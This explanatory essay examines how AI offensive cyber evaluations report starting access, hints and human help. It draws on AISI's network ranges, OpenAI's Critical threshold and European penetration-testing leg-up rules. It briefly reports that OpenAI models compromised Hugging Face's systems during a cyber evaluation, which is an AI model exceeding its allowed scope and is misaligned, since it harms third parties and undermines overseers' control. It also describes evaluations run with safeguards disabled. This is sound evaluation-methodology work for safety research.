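# Reporting the starting conditions and human help in AI offensive cyber evaluations

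## What an offensive cyber evaluation measures

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Exploiting a weakness means using it to make a system do something its owner never allowed. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and governments and specialist firms run them too. The closest older practice is the penetration test, an authorised attack that an organisation commissions on its own systems to find their weaknesses. Penetration testers had conventions for reporting these attacks long before AI models were tested.

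Governments and companies act on the results of these evaluations. Axios reported in July 2026 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. It added that without new tests, policymakers and corporate security teams would have no clear way to predict what those models can do.

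An offensive cyber evaluation usually tests an agent, which is an AI model running in a loop with tools. The model proposes a command, the software around it (the scaffold) executes the command and returns the output, and the model proposes the next one. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, gives up or exhausts its budget. Evaluators often count that budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run is one attempt at one task, from a fresh start to a stop. Runs at the same task can go quite differently, so evaluators repeat them and report the share that succeed.

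The simplest target is a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". A cyber range is a more elaborate target, a simulated network of several machines built for attack practice or testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that imitates a corporate network and that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average.

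### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists often describe an attack as a sequence of stages called a "kill chain". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the larger AI companies, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that AI developers do the same when they work out how somebody might misuse a model. Five stages are enough for this section.

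1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target, such as which machines answer and what software they run.
2. Initial access: the attacker gets into the network or system for the first time, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a public web server.
3. Privilege escalation: the attacker turns the limited rights of an ordinary account into those of an administrator.
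4. Lateral movement: the attacker goes from one machine to others on the same network.
5. Objective: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, whether that is copying records, halting a factory or taking over the whole network.

In real intrusions, attackers return to earlier stages. After reaching a second machine, they have to look around again and often need to escalate privileges again. Many evaluations cover only part of the sequence. AISI gave the model network access at the start of The Last Ones, so the runs don't test breaking in from outside. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives the model a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and tests whether it can produce a working exploit, a skill that an attacker needs at one or two of the stages.

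### A success rate is conditional

Three successes in ten runs is an estimate of a probability, and the probability is a conditional one:

P(success | model, starting access, information, scope, tools and effort, human help, target)

The bar means "given". The terms to its right are the conditions of the measurement: which model the evaluators ran, its starting position, what they told it, which systems and actions they permitted, what software, time and money it had, what people did for it, and what it was attacking. If any of these changes, the expression refers to a different quantity. The earlier result remains correct for the original conditions, but applying it to the new ones requires further argument.

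The Decoder, a technology news site, reported AISI's result under the subheading "Anthropic's Claude Mythos can autonomously hack corporate networks". AISI's own conclusion was that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. The text beneath the subheading explains that the network was a simulation, but the subheading alone is a much broader claim than AISI's.

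Part of the trouble lies in the word "can". One favourable case is enough to make the subheading true: some corporate network, under some conditions, that the model sometimes takes over. Most readers will hear a claim about corporate networks in general, which is a claim about an average:

P(success | model) = Σ P(success | model, c) × P(c)

Here c runs over every combination of conditions that an attacker might meet, and P(c) is the frequency of that combination. AISI estimated one term of this sum. A test on a single range provides none of the weights P(c), so no one can calculate the average from the 3 in 10 result alone.

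With only ten runs, chance also makes the success rate uncertain. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to about 60% (Wilson's method). More runs on The Last Ones would narrow the interval, but every run would still start with network access already granted.

Reports also need to specify which checkpoint, or saved version, of a model was tested. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the difference from the earlier result. Still, a report that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" could cite either figure.

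"Success" needs to be defined as carefully as the test conditions, because it has more than one meaning. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security laboratory that works with AI developers, tested an OpenAI model on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios. The model solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so a writer could truthfully report either 90% or 59% from the same runs.

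### OpenAI's Critical threshold, phrase by phrase

Developers have tied large decisions to conditions of this sort. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's rulebook for models that could cause severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its upper level for cyber capability is "Critical", and the prescribed response is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model can reach the level by either of two routes:

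- The zero-day route: with tools, the model can find flaws unknown to the software's maker (zero-days) and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention".
- The whole-attack route: the model can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from beginning to end against "hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

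On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in some training and said that its largest planned training run was on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had placed Astra at the Critical level, its first model there, and two days later it released GPT-6 Astra to the public. OpenAI still uses the level, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November,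 has a section on the evaluations that inform it.

Evaluators who use the phrase "without human intervention" have to record what people did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, repeats a plain-language version of the threshold that is looser. It describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some of the steps. The tests were stricter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the experts in charge could supervise for safety and validation but could not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research. In one borderline case, Astra first broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the production version and asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The framework doesn't specify whether such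 a request is an intervention, but readers can judge for themselves because OpenAI reported it.

"Hardened" describes the target, but the word has no agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum found that several companies' thresholds refer to well-protected targets, but that there is little consensus on which security practices qualify. Meta at least gives examples, a network with every patch installed and multi-factor authentication. In the Astra system card, OpenAI's experts reported that Astra compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular, testing the same model, saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. These statements can both be true if the two teams used different standards, but then each team needs to say which protections were switched on. In one of Irregular's browser tests, the content sandbox, which confines hostile code from a web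 page, was off, and Irregular noted that a complete attack would need a second flaw to escape it. OpenAI's browser exploit did escape the sandbox. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the product names and detailed configurations, since some systems may remain unpatched, but without them outsiders cannot check how well protected the targets were.

"Given only a high level desired goal" limits both the information and the access a model starts with. An instruction to take control of a company's payment system would qualify, but not if it came with a network map, a working password or a hint about the weakest server. In the browser and operating-system tests, Astra received the target's source code along with its objective. This makes those tests weaker evidence for the whole-attack route, though not for the zero-day route, whose wording doesn't limit information. Evaluators should therefore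 say which route they are testing. The operating-system exploit also started from an unprivileged account on the machine and gained full control, so it covered only part of a whole attack.

The rest of the threshold's wording also sets conditions. The 2025 text specifies a "tool-augmented" model. OpenAI's 2026 restatements omit that adjective, though the plain-language version keeps the idea with "the right tools and access". Astra had OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold, web access, debuggers and up to 64 subagents (further copies of the agent, working on parts of the job). To judge whether a model meets the "many" condition, readers need the number of systems that the agent attacked and failed to break as well as the number it broke. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, the figures were 86 solved out of 226. The threshold doesn't mention effort, so a model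 that needs 12 hours and one that needs a year of computing could both meet it. They would pose very different dangers, so evaluators also have to report the hours, tokens and number of attempts.

### Overstatement and understatement

When a report leaves conditions out, readers can credit the agent with too much or too little. They credit it with too much when the report doesn't mention the help it received or how easy the target was. AISI disclosed that The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and said it therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Help can also come from the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated, because in one task the model failed with the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in.

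An evaluation can also understate a model's ability. If weak tools or a small budget hold the agent back and the report does not mention them, the reader concludes that the model lacks the skill. AISI stopped its runs on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, while performance was still improving. Refusals can have the same effect, because a model that declines a task scores zero on it whatever its ability. OpenAI's framework therefore has evaluators use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but OpenAI still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AISI likewise disabled the cyber safeguards of the two models that solved Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route to compromise (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

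A failure needs as much context as a success. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The Decoder reported that a later checkpoint completed both of AISI's ranges.

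Both errors can affect the same figure, and they do not necessarily cancel out. On The Last Ones, the lack of defenders raises the success rate compared with an attack on a real company, while the token limit lowers it. Ten runs on one range cannot show the size of either effect. Which error matters more depends on the reader. For a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, a figure that is too low is the more dangerous error, so OpenAI's preference for strong tools and few refusals makes sense. But the same preference makes the figure more likely to mislead readers into overestimating the product on sale if they assume the figure describes it.

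## How penetration testers report access, scope and help

A bank whose penetration testers reached its payment system needs to know whether they started from the internet or from an employee's desk, because the fixes would differ. Several organisations have therefore set out what testers should agree beforehand and record afterwards. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers security testing in general. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), written by practitioners, has a chapter on what reports should contain. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) applies to businesses that handle payment cards. European financial authorities have the fullest rules on helping testers who get stuck.

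### Scope and rules of engagement

The scope of a test is the systems the testers may test and the actions they may take. Under NIST's guide, the client and the testers agree on the scope in a written assessment plan. The plan lists the authorised systems by network address, and the systems that the testers must leave alone. NIST gives the example of a payroll database that the organisation considers too important to risk. The plan also covers prohibited activities, working hours, where the testers will attack from, and their equipment and tools.

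Some clients use rules of engagement, the agreed limits on how testers may carry out the test, alongside or instead of an assessment plan. NIST's version repeats the contents of the plan and also authorises acts that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. Testers may deviate from either document only with specific permission, normally in writing. PTES's *Reporting* requires testers to list in the final report every change made to the objectives during the test and to attach the letter of amendment.

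Readers need to know the exclusions because a test provides no evidence about a system the testers never touched, and because an exclusion can close off the easiest route to the other systems. If the payroll database holds an administrator's password, testers who have to avoid it may find the rest of the network harder to take over than a criminal would.

Other conditions are easier to overlook. NIST lets administrators set their intrusion detection systems to ignore the testers' machines when that suits the test's goals, but such a test cannot show whether the alarms work. A firewall between the testers and the target can hide flaws that testers inside it would find. NIST also warns that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before a test they know about and relax them afterwards, so it matters whether the defenders had notice.

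### Starting position and knowledge

Under NIST's guide, testers who play an outsider receive the target's network addresses and no other real information. Testers who play an insider start behind the firewall with some access, usually an ordinary employee's, and the information such an employee would have. NIST's template for rules of engagement has a place to record whether the access is user-level or administrator-level. Many practitioners now call a test an "assumed breach" when it starts with a foothold, a position inside the target from which an attacker can continue. Such a test doesn't examine how an attacker would break in.

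The PCI Security Standards Council restricts where testers start. Its standard protects the cardholder data environment, the part of a business that stores, processes or transmits card data. Testers who work only from inside that environment do not satisfy the requirement, because they never attack the barrier around it. Testers who break through the barrier from outside may continue testing inside.

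What testers know about a target is separate from where they start. The PCI Council defines black-box testers as having no prior knowledge of the target's internal structure, grey-box testers as having partial knowledge, and white-box testers as having full knowledge. A tester with a complete network map may still have no account, so a report has to give both the tester's knowledge and their starting access.

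The colour labels are also too vague on their own, so readers need a list of what the testers received to judge their advantage. In NIST's usage for software, a white-box tester analyses the source code, a black-box tester has only the finished program, and grey-box testing combines the two methods. A reader could therefore take "grey-box" to mean that the tester had half the documentation or all the source code. "Partial knowledge" can mean a product name or a list of every server.

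In its 2015 guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council said that black-box tests "offer very little in the way of value" for its purposes, while white-box and grey-box tests produce more accurate results. The council later softened this position. The change log of its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) records a clarification on black-box testing, and Drummond's *PCI Pen Test Checklist* (2021), from a compliance firm that cites the revised version, warns only that a black-box test may need more time, money and resources. The preference for informed testers remains, and it makes sense for a client with a fixed budget, since testers who spend a week working out which servers exist have a week less to look for flaws in them.

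### What goes into the report

NIST asks for little in the report itself. An internal report should include the test methodology, results, analysis and a plan for repairs. Most of the starting conditions are in the assessment plan or the rules of engagement, which the client has signed and NIST tells the testers to keep. Testers who keep a manual activity log should record at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machine used, the machine attacked, the tool, the command and any comments. Someone inside the organisation can use these documents together to reconstruct what happened.

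A PTES report includes more information. Its technical part opens with the people involved on both sides, the assets, the objectives, the scope, the approach and the "strength" of the test. For the attack, testers give a timeline, the targets they selected, the attacks they tried and the level of access they gained. They list both the machines they broke into and those they failed to exploit, and for phishing they give the ratio of successes to failures.

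The PCI Security Standards Council's penetration testing guidance includes a checklist that a client or assessor can use to check that a report is complete. In a copy of *PCI SSC Penetration Testing Guidance* posted by cmlh (2019), the questions cover the testers' credentials, their independence from the managers of the tested systems, the dates of the work and whether the report documents the scope clearly. They also cover the perspective of the attack and any constraints on it. A summary by the security firm Network Intelligence, *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Guidance*, also lists the limitations to the scope and the tools used.

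A test's dates and limitations affect what it means when the testers fail to get in. NIST points out that testers often have to work within set hours, while real attackers do not. If testers find no way in over five nights, the client has learned something about what five nights of effort can achieve, but much less about what an attacker who can wait for months could do.

### Leg-ups

When testers get stuck, the client can let the test end there or help them past the obstacle. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for testing banks and other important institutions, includes a formal procedure for helping them. A red team, a group of testers who imitate particular attackers, works against the institution's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The institution's defenders do not know about the test. A small control team inside the institution runs it, and test managers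 from a public authority oversee it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives this approach, which it calls threat-led penetration testing, legal force for major financial firms. It defines a leg-up as assistance or information that the control team provides so that testers can continue an attack path when they are "not able to advance on their own" and no other reasonable alternative exists. A lack of time or resources counts as a reason for giving one. The Commission sorts leg-ups broadly into information and access.

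Most of the work on a leg-up comes before anyone needs it:

1. For each expected attack path, the testers write into the test plan which leg-ups they might need. ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) asks them to state what each leg-up entails, who will grant it, by what deadline, and by what procedure.
2. The control team and the authority approve the plan. The control team then prepares the accounts, devices or documents without alerting the defenders.
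3. If the testers reach a deadline without reaching the milestone, the control team supplies the planned leg-up. Anything new or altered needs the approval of both the control team and the test managers.
4. The testers log the leg-up and carry on towards the next target.

The ECB separates leg-ups from information that the institution shares in advance to save time. Sharing that information makes the test grey-box, and the testers outline it in the plan. Both are meant to make up for constraints that criminals don't have. The ECB also says it should be evident that an advanced attacker with more time and no scruples could have obtained the information shared in advance.

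The security firm mnemonic ranks the forms of leg-up, which neither the ECB's guidance nor the regulation does. Its field guide, *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, recommends information first, then assistance with a task, and direct access only as a last choice, so that testers get the least help that will move the test forward. The firm wrote the guide because the official texts often leave out when and how to use leg-ups. The guide rules out some help altogether, including switching off security controls and handing over the final target.

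One of its cases shows why the form of help matters. The red team controlled a Windows server and was waiting for a particular administrator to log in so it could steal the login ticket that Windows creates. Because the wait could have been long, the control team had another administrator with identical rights log in. The red team still had to steal the ticket, and the theft left the same traces for the defenders to notice as it would have without the help. Giving the red team a password on paper would have saved the same time but left no such traces.

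After the test, leg-ups must appear in two reports. The European Commission requires the testers' report to list "leg-ups granted, if any", along with deviations from the plan, targets reached and missed, and attack paths that succeeded and failed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also calls for leg-ups in the management summary and in the account of each scenario, which must include any other "allowance" the control team made. The testers should say how sophisticated an attacker would actually have needed to be, even if the testers set out to imitate a state's hackers.

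The institution then writes a shorter report for senior managers and authorities who took no part in the test. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), this report should leave out sensitive technical detail but include the leg-ups, presented with the targets captured and missed. For example, if the red team reached the payment system after the bank gave it an account, an executive would read both facts in the same chapter.

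The attestation is the one document that can omit leg-ups. The authority issues it at the end of the test, and other authorities can use it to recognise the test. The European Commission's list of its minimum contents includes the dates, the functions in scope and the length of the attack phase in calendar days, but not leg-ups. This omission does little harm, because the attestation certifies that a proper test took place, not how far the testers got.

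### One leg-up, from blocked step to result

In another of mnemonic's cases, the red team was imitating attackers who break into a web server and plant a web shell, a small program through which they can send the server commands. mnemonic's log template has fields for the leg-up, the reason, the type, what it compensates for, the condition for releasing it and its status. Arranged as one entry, with the steps before and after the help, the case looks like this:

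| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Blocked step | Initial access: weeks of attempts on a few internet-facing servers produced no usable flaw |
| Earlier leg-up | Information about file paths on the servers, which led nowhere |
| Help given | The control team installed a web shell for the red team |
| Type | Access |
| Compensates for | Not finding an exploitable flaw in the time available |
| Condition for release | Two weeks of external testing without success, and no result from the information leg-up |
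| Approval | The authority's team agreed |
| Achieved afterwards | The red team used the web shell to complete the whole scenario |

Readers of this entry can separate what the red team did from what it was given. The team completed the later stages itself, using a stealthy web shell of its own design, but it did not break in. The claim that a real attacker could have broken in rests on threat intelligence and earlier incidents elsewhere. That may be good evidence, but the test did not add to it. Once the web shell was in place, the team was in effect running an assumed-breach test.

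Listing the failed leg-up is also useful, because without it a reader would think that the team needed help once, when it received a hint, could not use it, and then needed far more help. mnemonic also tracks requests that the authorities refuse and leg-ups that the red team withdraws. It gives every leg-up a code tied to its scenario, because help in one scenario does not carry over to another. The full table for each scenario goes in an appendix to the final report.

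mnemonic has a good answer, for a penetration test, to the objection that installing the web shell was cheating. It says that such a test is meant to teach the organisation as much as possible. Spending the remaining weeks on unlikely flaws would have taught the organisation less than watching how its defenders coped with an intruder on a web server.

### The reversal of tester and target

That answer suits an AI evaluation poorly because the evaluation is meant to measure the AI's abilities, whereas a penetration test is meant to find weaknesses in the target. This difference matters even when both involve the same commands against the same kind of machine.

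European rules for penetration tests try to ensure in advance that the testers are competent. Under the European Commission's regulation, an external red team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such tests and at least two more testers with two years each. If that team fails to get in, the likely reason is the defences or the short time. An AI evaluator, by contrast, often built the target and knows its weaknesses, but doesn't know how skilled the agent is.

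The reversal explains why penetration testers are comfortable with being given information. In the ECB's experience, an institution gains more from a test when it gives its testers more relevant information. Giving an AI agent the same information changes what the evaluator is measuring.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Take the five stages of an intrusion, and let p₁ to p₅ be an agent's chance of completing each stage once it has completed those before. Then

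P(whole attack) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

A leg-up that supplies initial access, the second stage, raises p₂ to 1. Suppose that p₂ is 0.1 without help and that the other four chances multiply to 0.5. The agent then completes the attack in 5% of runs without help and 50% with help. These numbers are invented, but in general, the harder the step the helper removes, the more the result exaggerates the agent's ability. Helpers step in where the agent is stuck, which tends to be at the hardest step.

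The same leg-up matters much less to the client of a penetration test. The client wants to know which flaws lie behind the web server and whether its staff will notice an intruder there, and both findings remain true whoever installed the web shell. The leg-up does make the testers' estimate of the skill an attacker would need less certain. The ECB also lists successful defence by the institution among the reasons for a leg-up, so a client that isn't told about the leg-up may not learn that its outer defences held.

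Limited time seems a better reason to help experienced red teams than to help AI agents. mnemonic argues that leg-ups compensate for advantages that real attackers have. It estimates that an advanced group can spend six months to two years on an attack, while a red team has four to six weeks for each scenario. This argument is plausible for experienced people, and in one case mnemonic's team concluded afterwards that it could have assembled most of the information itself. Agents also work under budgets, so an evaluator might say that a hint only saved tokens. But part of the evaluation's purpose is to learn whether the agent would have found the answer with more time. The evaluator can test this by running the agent for longer without the hint.

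AI evaluators can still use leg-ups. If AISI had helped Mythos Preview past the part of the Cooling Tower range where it got stuck, the run would also have produced evidence about the later stages. That evidence would have measured p₃ to p₅, and AISI would have had to report it separately from the unaided runs.

The European practice of planning leg-ups in advance is worth copying for the same reason. Evaluators who set a deadline and a hint beforehand can treat every run alike. If they decide during a run that the agent is close enough to success to deserve help, promising runs get more help than others, and the success rate reflects the evaluators' judgement as well as the agent's skill.

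An AI report therefore needs more detail about help than penetration testers usually give. "One information leg-up" is enough for a bank's managers, but a reader who wants to judge an agent needs the exact words of the hint, the point in the run at which it came, what the agent had already tried, and which runs received it. The report should also give separate success rates with and without help. If three runs in ten succeed unaided and four more succeed after a hint, the success rate is seven in ten only for an agent with someone ready to help. The report should treat other small human contributions the same way, including those a red team would be unlikely to write down, such as restarting a crashed tool.

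The standard that applies depends on the purpose of the test, whatever software runs it. A company that uses an AI agent to find weaknesses in its own network is commissioning a penetration test, and the ordinary record of leg-ups is enough. That record is no longer enough if someone later cites the result as evidence of what the agent can do.

### What the convention lacks

Penetration testers have no convention for reporting repeated runs, because they rarely do them. The ECB treats one test every three years as normal and describes the tests as snapshots. Evaluators can reset an AI agent and a simulated network as often as the budget allows, but a human team cannot forget the network it has just attacked. Evaluators have to report the number of runs and how they chose any run they describe in detail, and no penetration-testing template has a field for either.

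Penetration testing reports also lack a measure of effort that suits AI agents. Testers count effort in days and people, and the EU attestation gives the length of the attack phase in calendar days. An agent that runs dozens of copies of itself can do in an afternoon what would take one copy weeks, so calendar time is a poor measure of its effort. The older reports have no equivalent for token limits, the number of parallel copies, cost, the model's version, its prompts or any safeguards that the evaluators switched off.

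Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to carry over from penetration-test reports to AI evaluation reports. Penetration-test reports give the testers' experience to reassure the client, and the ECB considers it beneficial for a red team to have worked with the kinds of system it will attack. An AI model's prior knowledge can be contamination, meaning that the training data included a solution to the test, so an AI report has to treat that knowledge as a possible explanation of the score.

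The two kinds of report also have different readers. A penetration tester writes for a client who approved the scope, holds the signed rules of engagement and can call with questions. A public reader of an AI evaluation has none of these advantages and usually can't find out what the report omits.

How much an evaluator can rely on the convention also depends on which document it follows, because the documents differ widely in what they cover and how binding they are. NIST's template, log and list of report contents have no separate field for help, and neither does the PTES outline. PTES presents its outline as base criteria and encourages testers to use their own formats. The PCI Security Standards Council calls its guidance supplemental to the actual requirements. Some organisations make such guidance binding on themselves. The University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard*,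 for example, requires testers to follow both the NIST and PCI guides. Only the European rules require a record of leg-ups, and they cover a limited set of financial firms. Most finished reports are confidential, so outsiders can seldom check how well testers follow any of these documents. If an AI developer writes that an evaluation "followed penetration-testing standards", readers cannot tell from that whether anyone helped the agent.

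## Where the attack starts

Penetration testers usually record whether they started outside or inside the organisation. An AI evaluation needs a finer division, because "inside" covers everything from a spare network socket in a meeting room to an administrator password for the whole network. The five levels of starting access below each spare the agent more of the work. They are a convenient division, not an industry standard.

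| Starting access | What the agent has | What the evaluator no longer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, on the internet | The target's name or public addresses | Nothing |
| Able to reach the internal network | A machine of its own that can send traffic to the target's internal machines | Getting past the firewall, through a public server or by tricking an employee |
| Foothold without credentials | The ability to execute commands on one of the target's machines, but no working password | Breaking into a first machine |
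| Ordinary user credentials | An account like an employee's | Stealing or guessing a first password |
| Administrator rights | Full control of one or more machines | Privilege escalation on those machines |

The omissions add up. An agent that starts with an employee's account has also skipped the firewall and the first break-in.

An ordinary user account can be more useful to an attacker than it seems. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent a red team against a large federal agency that had no warning of the test. CISA later reported that the team gained access to an employee's workstation by tricking that person into opening a malicious file. Without any special rights, the team could then query hundreds of megabytes of data from the agency's directory, the database of its accounts and machines. On an open file share, it found a former employee's list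 of passwords, several of them for privileged accounts. An evaluator who gives an agent an account like this may also be giving it the means to map the network and find passwords.

A report should name the part of the network that the starting access covers, because administrator rights in one part may be less useful to an attacker than an ordinary user's rights in another. CISA's team had earlier entered the same organisation through an unpatched web server, in a part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system. It cracked a weak password from an old backup file, which gave it administrator rights on many of the Solaris machines, and a second stolen password gave it those rights on the rest. It still could not enter the Windows section, because it had no credentials there. The phished employee's workstation gave the team only an ordinary user's rights, but it was in the Windows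 section and led to a complete takeover of that section.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones shows how easily readers can lose track of the starting position. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes a simulated company with about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections of a network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

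The average of 22 steps includes the three complete runs. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the complete runs account for 96 of them. The seven failed runs completed the other 124, an average of about 18 each, which is a little over halfway.

The results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, the range with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

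In its April post, AISI described The Last Ones as "spanning initial reconnaissance through to full network takeover", but later limited its conclusion to systems "where access to a network has been gained". These descriptions seem to conflict because reconnaissance usually comes before initial access in lists of attack stages. A reader could reasonably take the first description to mean that the model broke in from outside.

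AISI's later posts resolve the conflict. In May, AISI wrote that in both ranges "initial access has already been gained", and in July that the attack chains "begin at the point of initial network access". The reconnaissance must therefore take place inside the network, where an intruder who has just arrived still has to find out which machines respond and what software they run. So the range can begin with reconnaissance and end with takeover without including the break-in that would normally come between them.

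None of these phrases identifies the exact rung where the agent starts. "Network access" best fits an agent that can reach the internal machines but controls none of them. "Initial access has already been gained" could equally describe an agent that starts on a company machine or with an employee's account. The posts don't make clear whether the early steps include stealing a first password, though AISI refers readers to a separate paper for more detail on the ranges.

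A headline that says a model attacked a company network "from start to finish" omits where the attack started. Figures also change meaning without the starting point. AISI's estimate that a human would need 20 hours excludes the time to get in, which the testers in the mnemonic case spent weeks trying to do without success. An average of 22 out of 32 steps is 69% of the range, not of an intrusion from the internet. AISI's own short descriptions can omit the condition too. Looking back in December, AISI called The Last Ones a simulated attack on "a small, weakly defended company network", which includes the size and the weak defences but not the granted access. Most headlines would have room for the condition, as in "Given a way in, AI takes over a simulated company network".

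AISI had good reasons to start the agent inside the network. A simulated company has no employees for an agent to deceive unless the builders simulate them too, and evaluators can still learn a lot about the later stages of an attack from a range that tests only those stages. Attackers can also get access without the agent's help. CISA mentions passwords from collections of stolen data on criminal markets, and AISI wrote in April of attackers who "direct and provide network access to models". If the concern is a criminal who already has access and hands the rest of the attack to an agent, the success rate from inside is the relevant one.

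### From an inside rate to an outside rate

Someone worried about an agent that does everything itself needs a different figure. The agent cannot reach its objective inside the network without first getting in, so

P(objective from outside) = P(initial access) × P(objective given access)

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of getting into a network and takes it over in every run that starts inside. Its success rate from outside is 0.3 × 1, or 30%. The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 runs from inside, so the same chance of entry would give it 18%, and a 5% chance would give it 3%. These chances of entry are invented, because AISI did not test entry.

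When nobody has tested entry, the outside rate is unknown. If the formula applies, the outside rate cannot be higher than the inside rate, because it is the inside rate multiplied by a probability. A result of 6 in 10 therefore allows an outside rate anywhere from zero to 60%, before accounting for the uncertainty of ten runs. AISI's runs give no basis for assuming that entry always succeeds, as a writer does by reporting the inside rate as the danger to companies in general, or that it almost never does, as a writer does by dismissing the result because the model "had to be let in".

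A small chance of entry at any one company may also understate the overall risk, because criminals who want money often have no particular victim in mind. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting into each of 100 companies, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets into at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or above 99%. A government that has to think about all 100 will care more about that figure than about the 5% that matters to each company.

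### When the multiplication goes wrong

The formula is exact if "access" means the same thing in both terms, but in practice it often doesn't. Evaluators measure the second term with access they chose to grant, whereas an attacking agent would have to work with whatever access it had gained.

CISA's test of the federal agency shows how much the route can matter. Take an invented agent attacking a similar network, with the Windows section as its objective. It gets in through the web server in 40% of attempts and by phishing in 10%, and never uses both routes in one attempt. From the web server it never reaches the Windows section. From the phished workstation it takes over the Windows section 80% of the time. The correct calculation treats each route separately:

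P(objective from outside) = Σ P(entry by route r) × P(objective given entry by route r)

This gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. An evaluator who gave the agent a workstation, measured 80%, and multiplied by the total 50% chance of entry would report 40%, five times the correct figure. In the real case, the team's access through the web server was less useful than the workstation, but zero is too low for it. CISA thought an attacker could probably have continued from the Solaris section with prolonged password guessing or with passwords from elsewhere, and its team later showed that the crossing was possible once it had Windows credentials.

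Access that an attacker wins may also disappear sooner than access that an evaluator grants. CISA published results from two further red-team tests in August 2026. At a water-sector organisation, defenders isolated three compromised workstations after 10, two and 20 minutes, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity*. The organisation's staff then gave a replacement foothold to the red team, which went on to take over the domain, the centrally managed part of the network. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) correctly reports full domain compromise at both organisations, but at the water organisation the attack from outside had failed and the takeover was an assumed-breach result.

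The red team gained initial access there three times, in the ordinary sense, but none of those footholds lasted long enough to be as useful as what the staff handed over afterwards. To use the formula, an evaluator would have to either count only entries that last or start the inside runs with a foothold that disappears after a few minutes. In a range without defenders, such as The Last Ones, nobody removes the foothold.

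The token budget creates a similar mismatch. AISI's agents could use their whole budget of 100 million tokens inside the network. An agent that started outside with the same budget would have used part of it to get in, and would probably have made less progress afterwards.

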